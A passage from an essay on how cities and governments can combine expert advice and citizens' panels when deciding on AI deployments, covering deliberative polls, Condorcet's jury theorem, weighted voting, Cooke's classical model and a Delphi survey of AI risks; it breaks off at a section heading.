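Pilkington and colleagues suggest bioethics as a working model for public policy, but its history includes a warning. In 1962 a clinic in Seattle had far fewer kidney machines than patients who would die without one. Doctors ruled out the medically unsuitable patients, and an anonymous committee of seven, mostly laypeople, chose which of the rest to treat. *Life* magazine reported that the members weighed factors such as income, marriage and churchgoing. The doctors were right that the choice wasn't medical, but they handed it to people who had no published criteria and answered to nobody.

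Later committees have had more rules. American regulations require boards that review research on human subjects to have at least five members, including a non-scientist and someone with no other connection to the institution. These boards can block a study. A single outsider among colleagues may find it hard to object, so the director might want at least two.

Britain's Warnock committee is a better model for a decision that will affect a whole country. In 1982 the government asked a group led by the philosopher Mary Warnock, including doctors, lawyers and a theologian, to consider the ethics of test-tube babies and research on embryos. Scientists could tell the committee that the first trace of a spinal column appears about two weeks after fertilisation, but not whether that mattered morally. The committee recommended a 14-day limit on embryo research, and several members published their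 dissent. Warnock thought having a clear limit that anyone could check was more important than finding the perfect number. Parliament debated for years before making the limit law in 1990.

The law lasted, but that doesn't show that 14 days was the right limit. People who believe that an embryo has the full rights of a person never accepted it. But unlike the Seattle patients, they could read the reasons and the dissents and lobby the people who had the final vote.

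### Being right and being in charge

Even if a philosopher had the right answer, the city would have no obligation to obey. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund, whose doubts about rule by experts came up earlier, replies to anyone who assumes otherwise, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He calls their mistake the "expert/boss fallacy."

In *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, Watson (2025) describes a patient offered surgery that would relieve chronic pain but rule out travel for six months, including visits to grandchildren. The patient can accept the surgeon's account of the operation and still turn it down. Governments sometimes do the same. Britain's vaccine advisers declined to recommend the COVID-19 vaccine for children aged 12 to 15 because they were unsure about its safety. A few days later the government authorised it anyway, citing the harm of isolation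 to children's schooling and mental health. Watson sees no contradiction, since the advisers had weighed medical risks and benefits, and the government had to weigh those against other considerations.

The surgery example is an easy one because the patient mostly decides for themselves. Voters decide for other people too, and the philosopher Jason Brennan's defence of *epistocracy*, or rule by the knowledgeable, starts from there. In *Against Democracy* (2016), Brennan agrees with Estlund that knowing more doesn't earn anyone the right to rule, but he argues that incompetence can disqualify people from ruling. Jurors who ignore the evidence and convict a defendant on a whim have wronged the defendant, however fairly the court picked them. Brennan thinks that uninformed voters wrong their fellow citizens in much the same way, and that people have a right to competent decisions when the state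 will force the results on them.

Someone would have to write the competence test, and the people who pass it may differ from those who fail in more than knowledge. Estlund worries that educated people could share biases, perhaps unidentified ones, that do more harm than their learning does good. Brennan replies that most voters try to support the common good rather than their own group's interests, so giving one group extra votes needn't hurt the others.

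*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to share Estlund's worry. It reports a May 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults about AI systems that might have experiences such as pain. The groups made similar forecasts. The median researcher gave a 25 per cent chance that systems with such experiences would exist by 2034, and the median member of the public gave 30 per cent. But 41 per cent of the public agreed that developers should never choose to build them and 31 per cent disagreed, while 17 per cent of researchers agreed and 59 per cent disagreed. A vote among researchers alone would therefore have reversed the public's answer. The groups may disagree partly about facts, since the public was also more likely to think that such systems would be dangerous.

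The two philosophers' positions may be closer in practice than they sound. Brennan considers a scheme from the political theorist Claudio López-Guerra that picks citizens at random and makes them study the issues before they may vote. This is nearly a citizens' panel, the main difference being that everyone else loses their vote.

### Three reasons to include the public

Organisers often say they should "involve the public" without saying why, and so choose a method that doesn't serve their purpose. There are at least three good reasons to involve the public.

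| Why include them | Whom to ask | How |
|---|---|---|
| They bear the risk | The people the system will act on | Give them representatives with real power, a way to appeal, and a way to refuse where possible |
| They know things | Anyone with relevant experience, however few | Search for them, interview them, and let them try the software |
| Their consent matters | Citizens in general | Hold a vote, ask elected officials, or convene a panel of randomly selected people |

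A method that suits one reason for consulting people can be useless for another. If one adult in 100 has applied for emergency housing, a randomly selected panel of 50 people would include no applicants about 60 per cent of the time (0.99^50 is 0.605). Such a panel could say what the city's residents think is fair, but it would be a bad way to find out why people give up halfway through the form. An activist who has helped 300 families with the form would be the right person to ask about that, but can't agree to anything on behalf of taxpayers.

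Consent is also harder to get for some deployments than for others. Utah can ask each patient whether to renew a prescription through an AI, because patients can decline. Housing applicants can't opt out of the queue, and a panel can't consent for them because nobody authorised its members to. The panel can show roughly what people like them would think after hearing the arguments, which is useful to a council that has to answer to those people later.

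### How a citizens' panel works

Panels come in two main forms. Members of a *citizens' assembly*, or a smaller *citizens' jury*, try to agree on recommendations. A *deliberative poll* asks people the same questions before and after they discuss a subject, and they don't have to agree. The steps are otherwise similar, and a poll that Meta organised with Stanford University in November 2025 illustrates them. In it, 319 Americans discussed AI glasses, which can record and interpret whatever the wearer sees (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026).

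Organisers typically invite a random sample of people and then choose among those who accept, so that the group matches the population on traits like age, sex and education. Matching can't remove every difference between those who accept and those who decline. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, note that deliberation takes so much time that well-resourced groups can end up over-represented. Paying participants and covering childcare help. Sample size also matters. In October 2025, for the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's law on AI decisions in areas such as housing and health care. With 52 people, chance alone can shift a result near 50 per cent by about 14 points either way, so the Colorado sample is too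 small to show much about how Coloradans differ from other Americans.

Participants then read a briefing. For the glasses poll, an advisory committee checked materials that listed arguments for and against each proposal. Whoever controls the briefing has a lot of influence, and some plans would give the AI industry a share of that control. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a social license for transformative AI* describes a council of 100 citizens who would choose among "constitutions", documents that set out how an AI should behave. AI experts in government and industry would compile the training materials for a three-month briefing, and some of the constitutions would come from the leading AI companies. Even if the citizens were independent, they could still see only options that suited the people who had prepared them.

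It helps if outsiders check the materials. *People Shaping AI*, from the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes a November 2025 forum on AI agents whose materials were reviewed by outsiders including the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit. The director could go further and let a critic of the housing software write the case against it, instead of asking the supplier to summarise the objections.

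The question put to the public should be prepared as carefully as the briefing. The glasses poll's three proposals about recording all assumed that people would wear the glasses. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) urges state officials to ask whether to use an AI system at all before they ask how. A panel on the housing software should likewise be free to decide that the software should not be used.

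Next, participants question experts. In the glasses poll, small groups met by video and wrote questions for panels of experts who disagreed with one another. This tests experts better than a lecture does, because an expert can't easily skip a weak point when a rival is there to raise it.

Small groups then discuss the proposals. Instead of human moderators, Stanford used software that ran the speaking queue, prompted quiet people to talk and intervened when someone was rude. At the end, some panels write a report, while polls repeat the survey. A control group fills in both surveys without taking part in the event, so that researchers can separate its effects from those of that month's news.

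### What people decided

These are some of the results from the glasses poll:

| Share of participants who... | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed glasses that always watch and decide for themselves when to record | 54.7% | 72.7% |
| Supported them | 18.2% | 16.0% |
| Wanted the wearer to control recording | 72.5% | 85.5% |
| Wanted workplaces and schools to set their own rules | 62.7% | 80.4% |
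| Wanted no rules about using the glasses in public | 35.8% | 24.3% |
| Thought AI had a positive impact on their life | 38.2% | 47.2% |

Opposition to always-on glasses rose by 18 points, but support fell by only about two. Most of the net change came from people who had been in the middle or had no opinion, so deliberation here seems to have helped undecided people decide more than it changed anyone's mind. Participants were also more open to glasses that work without asking permission if the glasses helped people with disabilities, for example by reading text aloud. A survey could easily have missed that exception.

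Participants became more positive about AI in general but turned against one use of it, so the discussion did not simply make them more cautious or more trusting. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI* reports that Meta's 2023 forum involved 1,545 people in four countries. Meta's 2024 forum covered five more. Both forums measured how positive participants were about AI, and the figure rose in all nine countries, by between 1.1 points in South Africa and 11.8 in Turkey. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that the share of Turkish participants who used AI also rose, from nearly 70 to 84 per cent.

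People may like AI more once they understand it, or an event run by an AI company may make AI seem normal, however fair its briefing. A control group can show that the event had an effect, but not why. A similar event run by a consumer group would be a better test.

The forum on AI agents is closer to high-stakes deployment. Its 503 participants, from the United States and India, favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical and financial ones. They became more open to those uses if the user had to approve an action before the agent completed it. Approval protects people only if the user notices mistakes, and the trials of doctors working with AI show that doctors often miss them. People on a panel can say what they want a safeguard to achieve without knowing whether it works.

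In 2019, Sabine van der Veer and colleagues asked two citizens' juries in England, each with 18 members, whether they would accept a less accurate AI if it could explain its decisions. The jurors preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching donated kidneys, but they valued explanations at least as much as accuracy for hiring and criminal justice. A general survey about whether AI should be explainable would have missed this difference, which is a good reason to ask a panel about one deployment at a time.

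Neither jury had to understand how the software worked, which partly answers the objection that citizens lack the time to grasp a technical subject. The AI & Democracy Foundation's *AI is a complex, technical policy area. Shouldn't experts make the decisions?* (2026) recommends giving panels mostly value questions, though it acknowledges that these can't be fully separated from technical ones. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a post from August 2026, advises against asking an assembly to diagnose a technical failure or choose an emergency response. An example of a question with about the right scope is whether a missed infection is more than 4.5 times as bad as a false alarm, because members only need to hear how each mistake affects people.

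### What happens to the report

Organisers can run a good panel and then ignore it. Malkin and Alnemr's *Big tech driven deliberative projects* describes projects of this kind commissioned by Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies rarely promise to follow the results. In 2023 OpenAI funded ten teams to test ways of gathering public input. In its call for proposals, quoted in Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, OpenAI said the experiments weren't meant to be binding, at least for the time being.

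Hélène Landemore, a political theorist who advised on the OpenAI programme, complains in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that it fell far short of what the company could have supported. She also criticises Anthropic. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project collected principles for an AI from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them. In some areas, that model's answers were less biased than the standard model's. But in January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its AI, Claude, written by a small internal team with a few outside experts.

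Governments do this too. President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's climate convention "without filter", but members complained that the law that followed had weakened them. Ireland's assembly on abortion fared better, partly because parliament took up its recommendation and called a referendum in 2018, in which about two-thirds of voters agreed to lift the constitutional ban.

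Before a housing panel meets, the council could commit to replying publicly to each recommendation within, say, two months, with reasons for anything it rejects. It shouldn't promise to do whatever the panel says, since the panel may not know the budget and voters can't remove its members. Having to reply would make ignoring the panel embarrassing, which is often the most influence an advisory body can have.

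### The debate that anyone could join

Random selection is expensive, so organisers may prefer to hold meetings that anyone can attend. Britain did this for "GM Nation?", its 2003 debate on genetically modified crops. The official report concluded that people were uneasy about the crops and that their attitudes hardened as they learned more. But the meetings mostly drew people who already cared about the subject.

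The effect can be large. Suppose that in a city of 100,000 adults, 10,000 strongly oppose some housing software and 90,000 mildly approve of it. If 2 per cent of the opponents and 0.1 per cent of the supporters attend a meeting, the room will contain 200 opponents and 90 supporters. Opponents would then make up 69 per cent of the meeting but only 10 per cent of the city's adults. Holding more meetings wouldn't fix this, because each would attract the same sort of crowd.

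An independent team led by the social scientist Tom Horlick-Jones evaluated the debate and faulted it for failing to reach people who weren't already involved. Some of the same researchers then ran a national survey and found that the wider public shared many of the concerns, but that outright opposition was probably lower than the debate had suggested. The meetings therefore gave a decent picture of people's concerns but a poor estimate of how common they were.

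Utah has been trying something similar with AI. The Daily Universe's *Utah Common Ground leads public forums on AI policy making* describes open meetings at a public library in May 2026 and an anonymous online poll. In the poll, 93 per cent of respondents wanted stronger precautions for young people who use AI, and 90 per cent wanted protection for workers whose jobs AI threatens. The poll doesn't show what share of Utahns agree. One organiser, Catherine Eslinger, said that full citizens' assemblies can be too costly, and a facilitator told the meeting, "We are not deciding policy today." That is a fair use of an open meeting, but it would be misleading to quote the 93 per cent to a legislator as the will of the people. Tech Policy Press' *Toward representative AI governance* already lists the Utah project among examples of "citizen assemblies".

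### An assembly on the pace of AI

All these panels concern particular products or policies, but Landemore wants an assembly to help decide how fast the most powerful AI should advance. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower progress and promised to give independent evaluators access like that of employees. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed within hours. Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, argue in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore 2026) that such agreement isn't enough, because each company fears that its rivals will race ahead, and the American and Chinese governments fear the same of each other.

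The essay compares this to a *stag hunt*, a problem from game theory. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, and then the stag escapes. Everyone prefers the stag, so a hunter leaves only for fear that someone else will.

Hunters who trust each other fairly well might still give up. Suppose, for example, that a share of the stag is worth four hares. A hunter should then stay if there is at least a 25 per cent chance that everyone else will. If each of the five other hunters is 75 per cent likely to stay, the chance that all five do is only about 24 per cent. If each is 90 per cent likely to stay, it is about 59 per cent. A modest increase in trust can therefore change the outcome without coercion.

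Landemore thinks this trust requires a way to verify what companies are doing and a witness whom all sides believe. The evaluators could verify this, but the companies bring them in and set the risk thresholds they apply, which won't reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. Landemore proposes that the witness be a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and governments.

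An assembly could plausibly fix part of this. Deciding how much risk is acceptable is a value question, and limits that the companies didn't write would carry more weight with their competitors. But an assembly can't inspect a model, so it would still depend on evaluators and would need a way to appoint its own. Someone must choose and brief its members, and an American official may distrust any process that a Chinese official accepts. An assembly would also be slow, so it would need to agree in advance on what should happen within days of an evaluator reporting a breach.

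In August Landemore had suggested starting faster, with an online consultation that AI companies would run through their own chatbots, followed by online discussions and then citizens' assemblies. Anthropic had already used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries within a week. Landemore accepts that input from an unrepresentative group would have limited legitimacy, and that AI models tend to flatten the world's moral differences when they summarise them. Because people choose whether to use a chatbot, such a consultation would have the same weakness as "GM Nation?" on a larger scale.

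The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and democratic publics* objects to the focus on random selection and deliberation, arguing that lasting publics matter more than temporary panels. The AIDS activists were a lasting public that nobody had selected at random, and they changed drug trials because they kept coming back for years. A citizens' panel usually disbands after its report, so it can't respond when the supplier updates the software.

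### Representatives for the people AI judges

According to the Federation of American Scientists, the AIDS campaigns also led officials at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to see the value of patients' knowledge. The agency now recruits and trains patients to take part in decisions about drugs, such as how to design a trial, what to measure and how to weigh a drug's benefits against its risks.

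In June 2026 the federation proposed something similar for AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a housing voucher or bail. It calls the people these systems judge "decision subjects". The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, would try including their representatives when it buys such systems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would try the same when it writes standards, and Congress could add the arrangement to new AI laws.

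The proposal's main advantage is that representatives who help to buy a system can object before anyone signs the contract, and can help choose between definitions of fairness like the ones that divided the two neighbourhoods. It also gives the seats to people who bear the risk, which is the reason for including them, instead of to a cross-section of the country.

The comparison with drugs is imperfect, because patients with the same disease generally all want a treatment that works, while people who apply for emergency housing compete for the same flats. The parents of the newborn and the man in the car may want opposite rules, and one representative can't speak for both. Training can also distance representatives from the people they speak for. New York's AIDS activists split after some of them became fluent in the science, and a representative who spends years among procurement officials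 may start to think like one.

The federation itself warns about "participation washing", in which an agency consults people for show but gives them no influence over the decision. A city can guard against this by writing down what the representatives may do. For the housing software, they might see the test results before the council does, question the supplier and publish a dissent. The city could appoint several, including someone who has waited a long time and someone who needed a home that night, and replace them every couple of years with more recent applicants.

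## Combining the advice

A council can decide how to weigh need against waiting time, but the housing director still won't know whether the software will rank urgent applications too low. Suppose four advisers have studied that question. The researcher says it will, while two engineers and a caseworker say it won't. The director could go with the majority, follow whoever has the best record, or combine all four opinions.

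### When a majority beats its members

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out an argument for majority voting. Suppose several people answer a yes-or-no question, each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority is then more likely to be right than any one of them, and a larger group does better still.

If three advisers are each right 70 per cent of the time, independently of one another, all three are right in 34.3 per cent of cases (0.7³). Exactly two are right in another 44.1 per cent (3 × 0.7² × 0.3), so the majority is right 78.4 per cent of the time. With five such advisers, the majority is right 83.7 per cent of the time. *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) gives a figure of more than 99 per cent for 13 people who are each right 80 per cent of the time.

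By the same arithmetic, when the members of a group are usually wrong, the majority is right even less often than each member. If each of three advisers is right 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right 35 per cent of the time. Programmers in METR's 2025 trial believed that AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down, and asking a hundred more of them would probably have made the wrong answer look more certain.

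### Weighing unequal advisers

Advisers are rarely equally good. If *p* is the chance that an adviser is right, the best weight for their vote is:

***w* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))**

The fraction is the odds that the adviser is right, so someone who is right 90 per cent of the time has odds of nine to one. Odds from independent advisers multiply, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the director can add up the weights on each side. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) credits the rule to Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush. Shapley and Grofman (1984) explore its implications in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*.

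| How often the adviser is right | Weight |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 70% | 0.85 |
| 80% | 1.39 |
| 90% | 2.20 |

Suppose the researcher is right 90 per cent of the time, the engineers 70 per cent and the caseworker 60 per cent. The three who trust the software have a combined weight of 2.10, and the researcher has 2.20. The odds are 9 to about 8.2 in the researcher's favour, which is a 52 per cent chance that the researcher is right. A director who launched or cancelled on that basis would be doing little better than tossing a coin.

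Adding weaker advisers can make a group more accurate than its best member. Shapley and Grofman consider a group in which two people are right 90 per cent of the time and three are right 60 per cent of the time. Following one of the best two gives 90 per cent accuracy, and a majority vote of all five gives 87.7 per cent. The weighted vote gives 92.7 per cent, because it follows the best two when they agree and lets the other three break the tie when they don't.

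A small change in one adviser's accuracy can also change the best way to combine everyone's advice. If three advisers are right 55, 60 and 70 per cent of the time, the director should follow only the third. If the weakest improves to 65 per cent, a simple majority becomes the best rule, and is right about 72 per cent of the time.

The weights assume that both answers were equally likely at the start and that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision* (1984) extends the theory to include the decision maker's preferences. Suppose launching unsafe software would be nine times as bad as holding back safe software. The weight in favour of launching must then exceed the weight against it by ln 9, or 2.20. Three independent advisers who are each right 70 per cent of the time exceed that margin if they all say "safe" (2.54), but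 not if one dissents (0.85). The majority needed among the factual advisers therefore depends on a moral judgment about how bad each mistake would be.

### Advisers who make the same mistake

If three advisers are each right 70 per cent of the time, their majority is right 78.4 per cent of the time only if their mistakes are unrelated. If they always err together, the majority is right 70 per cent of the time, no better than one adviser. Advisers can make the same mistakes because they trained in the same place, work for the same company or read the same test report.

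*Why Are Experts Correlated?* gives a formula for how many independent experts a group is worth when its members estimate a number and are equally accurate:

***J* / (1 + (*J* − 1) × ρ)**

Here *J* is the number of experts and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. Ten engineers whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.8 independent ones, a hundred are worth 1.98, and no number of them is worth more than two. One engineer and one equally accurate caseworker are worth two if their errors are unrelated.

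A panel from several fields can therefore judge better than a panel from one field, even if the members from other fields are less accurate. Suppose three engineers are each right 70 per cent of the time and always err together. The director replaces two of them with a caseworker and an advice-charity volunteer, each right 65 per cent of the time. If the new group's errors are unrelated, its majority is right 74 per cent of the time. If the two newcomers were each right only 55 per cent of the time, the majority would be right less often than the engineers were. *The Composition of Optimally Wise Crowds* finds that diversity and individual accuracy trade off linearly in large forecasting groups.

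People with different job titles can make the same mistake. The economists and machine-learning experts who forecast the result of METR's trial made almost exactly the same one. The director therefore needs people who learned about the problem in different ways.

When advisers do make the same errors, Shapley and Grofman suggest treating them as one bloc with one weight. Five engineers who are each right 70 per cent of the time and always agree should get a combined weight of 0.85. A caseworker who is right 75 per cent of the time has a weight of 1.10 and should prevail over them. A director who counted the engineers separately would give them a total of 4.24 and side with them, even though the caseworker is more likely to be right.

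### What to put to the vote

Even a sound voting rule can lead to opposite decisions, depending on whether advisers vote on each condition separately or on all of them together. Suppose the city should launch only if the software ranks accurately, caseworkers will use it properly and the form collects the right facts. Of five advisers, one doubts the accuracy, another the caseworkers and a third the form, while the other two have no doubts. Each condition passes by four votes to one, which suggests launching. But if the director asks whether all three conditions are met, three of the five say no.

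Asking for probabilities avoids much of this. If each of the three conditions is 80 per cent likely to hold and they are unrelated, the chance that all of them hold is 51 per cent (0.8³). The director can also get each probability from the people who know about that condition, instead of asking all five about everything.

### Nobody knows *p*

The director would need to know how often each adviser is right about software that nobody has used in this city, and there is seldom any record of that for a new deployment. Records from similar work help less than they seem to, because a short record can't reliably distinguish a better adviser from a worse one. An adviser who is right 90 per cent of the time has a 39 per cent chance of getting exactly nine out of ten past questions right, and one who is right 80 per cent of the time has a 27 per cent chance. If the researcher's true figure is 80 per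 cent, the researcher's weight falls to 1.39 and the other three advisers together outweigh it.

Short records can also produce absurd weights. Someone who got five out of five right has an estimated *p* of 1, which gives them an infinite weight and lets them outvote any number of colleagues. A common remedy is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which makes the record six out of seven and the weight 1.79.

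There are ways to estimate competence without a track record, but they have serious flaws. Grofman and colleagues describe a theorem for marking a true-or-false exam without an answer key, by scoring each person on how often they agree with the majority. This works if people's mistakes are unrelated. If most of a field shares a mistake, the method gives the lowest marks to whoever spotted the error. It would have done this to aerosol scientists rated alongside infection specialists in March 2020. Experts can also rate one another, but Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, cite a review of six panels in which these ratings tracked years of experience and publications rather than performance.

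The director can at least try a range of plausible figures. If the researcher's view wins at 90 per cent but loses at 85, the vote hasn't settled the question, and the city should spend its money on another test.

### Cooke's model

The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a way to measure experts' performance during the consultation itself. His *classical model* asks for numbers with ranges instead of yes-or-no votes. It works in these steps:

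1. **Write seed questions.** These are questions from the experts' own field whose answers the organiser knows, or soon will, but the experts don't. General knowledge won't do, because experts are no better at it than anyone else and it doesn't predict how they will do on the real questions. The director might ask how many applicants caseworkers moved up the queue after a visit last quarter.
2. **Collect ranges.** For each seed question and each real question, every expert gives a middle estimate, a low figure that they think the truth has a 5 per cent chance of falling below, and a high figure that it has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding.
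3. **Score calibration.** About one true answer in ten should fall outside an expert's ranges. If three or more out of ten do, a well-calibrated expert would have had a 7 per cent chance of doing that badly. For five or more, the chance is 0.2 per cent. The model's own test also checks how the answers fall on either side of the middle estimates. The score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.
4. **Score information.** Narrow ranges earn more than wide ones. "Between 5 and 10 per cent of applicants" is more useful than "between 3 and 90 per cent".
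5. **Set the weights.** Multiply the two scores. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight, and the rest get weight in proportion to their product. The analyst picks the cut-off that makes the combined forecast score best on the seed questions.
6. **Combine.** Average the experts' probabilities on the real question using those weights.

Here is an invented example with a cut-off of 0.05:

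| Adviser | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data scientist | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 53% |
| Researcher | 0.30 | 1.5 | 0.45 | 47% |
| Head of department | 0.0004 | 2.5 | 0.001 | 0 |

The head of department gave the narrowest ranges and was nearly always wrong. Calibration scores can differ between experts by a factor of thousands, and information scores usually by about three, so an expert can't make up for bad calibration by giving narrow ranges. If the data scientist gives a 10 per cent chance that the software will bury more than five urgent applications a month, and the researcher gives 30 per cent, the combined figure is about 19 per cent.

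Colson and Cooke describe a study of what invasive species arriving on ships had cost the American side of the Great Lakes. Nine experts answered 13 seed questions on matters such as fish catches, and the true answers later appeared in official reports. The experts' calibration scores ranged from about one in a billion to 0.45. A plain average of all nine scored 0.044, while the weighted combination used only two of them and scored 0.93. The two methods gave similar middle estimates, but the plain average's ranges were about a third wider.

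### Does weighting beat a plain average?

In an early comparison, Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 studies. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that this test favoured Cooke's weights because it used his model's scoring formula and the same seed questions that had set the weights.

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, ran a fairer test on 33 later studies. They set the weights with 80 per cent of each study's seed questions and scored the results on the rest. Cooke's weights scored higher than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about once in a thousand times if the two methods were equally good. Cooke was testing his own method, though, and the score still rewarded narrow ranges. Equal weights were better calibrated, but Cooke's weights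 scored higher overall because their forecasts were about twice as informative.

A World Health Organization project on which foods spread disease found a similar trade-off. *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods* reports that weighting experts by performance had the better combined score in 62 per cent of cases, while equal weights were slightly better calibrated. For a high-stakes deployment, a range that is too narrow may be more dangerous than one that is too wide, since it can exclude the bad outcome that the city most needs to plan for.

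The seed questions are another weakness. Most of the 33 studies used ten. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgments. The answers may also depend on a common cause. If the questions all concern one unusually cold winter, a good expert can miss several through a single piece of bad luck. In Calleo's simulations in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026), a test meant to fail 5 per cent of well-calibrated experts failed up to 68 per cent of them. This is a reason for caution about Colson and Cooke's finding that only 87 of some 320 experts passed at the 5 per cent level.

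Equal weights are a sensible default for a small panel of carefully chosen people. Cooke's weights are more useful if the panel is uneven and the city can write good seed questions. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) reports similar results from testing both methods on panels of language models. Equal averaging was competitive when every model was strong but became fragile when unreliable ones were added.

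The model can also exclude people. In 15 of the 33 studies, one version of it gave all the weight to a single expert. A former applicant who is bad at stating ranges would get no weight, even if they know why people give up on the form. They need a chance to tell the others what they know before anyone settles on a number.

### The Delphi method

The *Delphi method* provides that chance. Over several rounds, experts answer separately and anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may revise their own. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior person to sway the rest, and reading the reasons can clear up disagreements that came from misunderstanding the question.

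*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, is a large recent example. Its 272 experts from 37 countries considered 24 kinds of AI risk in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three. They rated harms only in areas they said they knew, so the number of raters varied from 34 to 163. For each risk they rated, they spread 100 points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses within five years. They spread the points once assuming that current practices continue and once assuming "pragmatic" efforts to reduce the risk.

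| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, current practices | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
| People using AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe under current practices. They rated AI users and the people AI affects as the most vulnerable, and gave the most responsibility to governments, regulators, standards bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI.

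The panel's make-up limits what these figures can support. Of the 227 members whose employer the study lists, nine worked for frontier AI companies, 12 for governments and 102 for universities. The panel therefore included few people from the groups it considered most responsible. Company staff would have had a stake in the answer, but they also know about unreleased models and planned safeguards. Of the 211 members whose region the study lists, two were from Africa and three from Latin America and the Caribbean. That is too few to show how AI risks look from those regions, which partly determines the study's ratings of who is vulnerable.

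The percentages are also beliefs that nobody has checked against results. The team didn't use seed questions, and it acknowledges that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Of the 826 invited experts the team could track, 163 took part, and the most worried may have been the most likely to accept. A ministry could reasonably use the results to decide which risks to examine first, but a hospital couldn't use them to decide whether to buy a particular chatbot.

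Each round of Delphi after the first makes the answers less independent, because people have seen what the others think. Whoever summarises the comments also has some influence, and in an example from the study's third round, an AI-written summary appeared above the experts' own words. Agreement in the last round is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement in the first. The director should keep the first-round answers and ask anyone who changed theirs why. Someone who moved because the caseworker explained what "family dispute" can mean had a good reason, unlike someone who moved because everyone else said 10 per cent.

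### Leave the value questions out

Condorcet's theorem assumes that there is a right answer. Grofman and colleagues acknowledge this, and allow that the standard could be something like justice or the public interest. But even if there is a right answer about whether a newborn's family should come before a man who has waited since March, nobody can write seed questions for it, so nobody can estimate an adviser's *p*. Shapley and Grofman suggest that the "correct" choice could sometimes mean whatever a majority of a vast number of voters would choose. On that definition, experts would only be guessing at public opinion, and a citizens' panel would be a better guide.

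Averaging people's values can also give arbitrary results. In the invented hospital, the choice between the two alert settings depended on whether a missed infection was more than 4.5 times as bad as a false alarm. If half of a committee says a miss is twice as bad and half says nine times, the average is 5.5, which favours the setting with more alerts. If the same people are asked how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss, half say one-half and half say one-ninth. The average is 0.31, which makes a miss about 3.3 times as bad and favours the other setting. The decision changes with the phrasing of the question, even though everyone's values stay the same.

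The distinction between facts and values also limits what the Delphi study can establish. The study treats disagreement about who is vulnerable as largely factual, so better evidence could reduce it. Disagreement about who is responsible is largely about values, such as how much blame belongs to a company that only supplies the computers. Further rounds might show the experts why they differ, but their average rating of responsibility still wouldn't be a factual finding.

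### Keep the dissent

Averages can also hide disagreement on questions of fact. Ten advisers' average estimate of the chance of serious harm is 20 per cent if they all say 20, but also if two say 90 and eight say 2.5. In the second case, the two may know something the others don't, or may have misread the test report, and the director should find out which before launching. The Delphi study's experts differed sharply in how likely they thought catastrophe was, which a single average for each risk doesn't show.

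A useful record of dissent includes what the person expects to happen, how likely they think it is, and what would show they were wrong. The charity volunteer might estimate a 60 per cent chance that the software will place someone fleeing violence in the bottom half of the queue within a month. The city can then have a caseworker read through the bottom half for such cases every week for the first month.

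An adviser who objects to everything will eventually be able to claim a correct warning, and officials can quote whichever objection suits them. Asking advisers for a probability and a date discourages this, because the city can score the predictions afterwards. After Chernobyl, some ecologists said they had warned the British government about the caesium in the hills. A dated note of what they told the ministry would have shown whether they had, and would have given officials a reason to call them when the three-week forecast failed.

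## Who should advise, who may veto and who decides

Whether a warning changes a deployment decision depends on the powers of the person who gives it. The volunteer who predicted that the software would cause the city to overlook an application from someone fleeing violence may be right, and the city may still launch the software.

### Five powers

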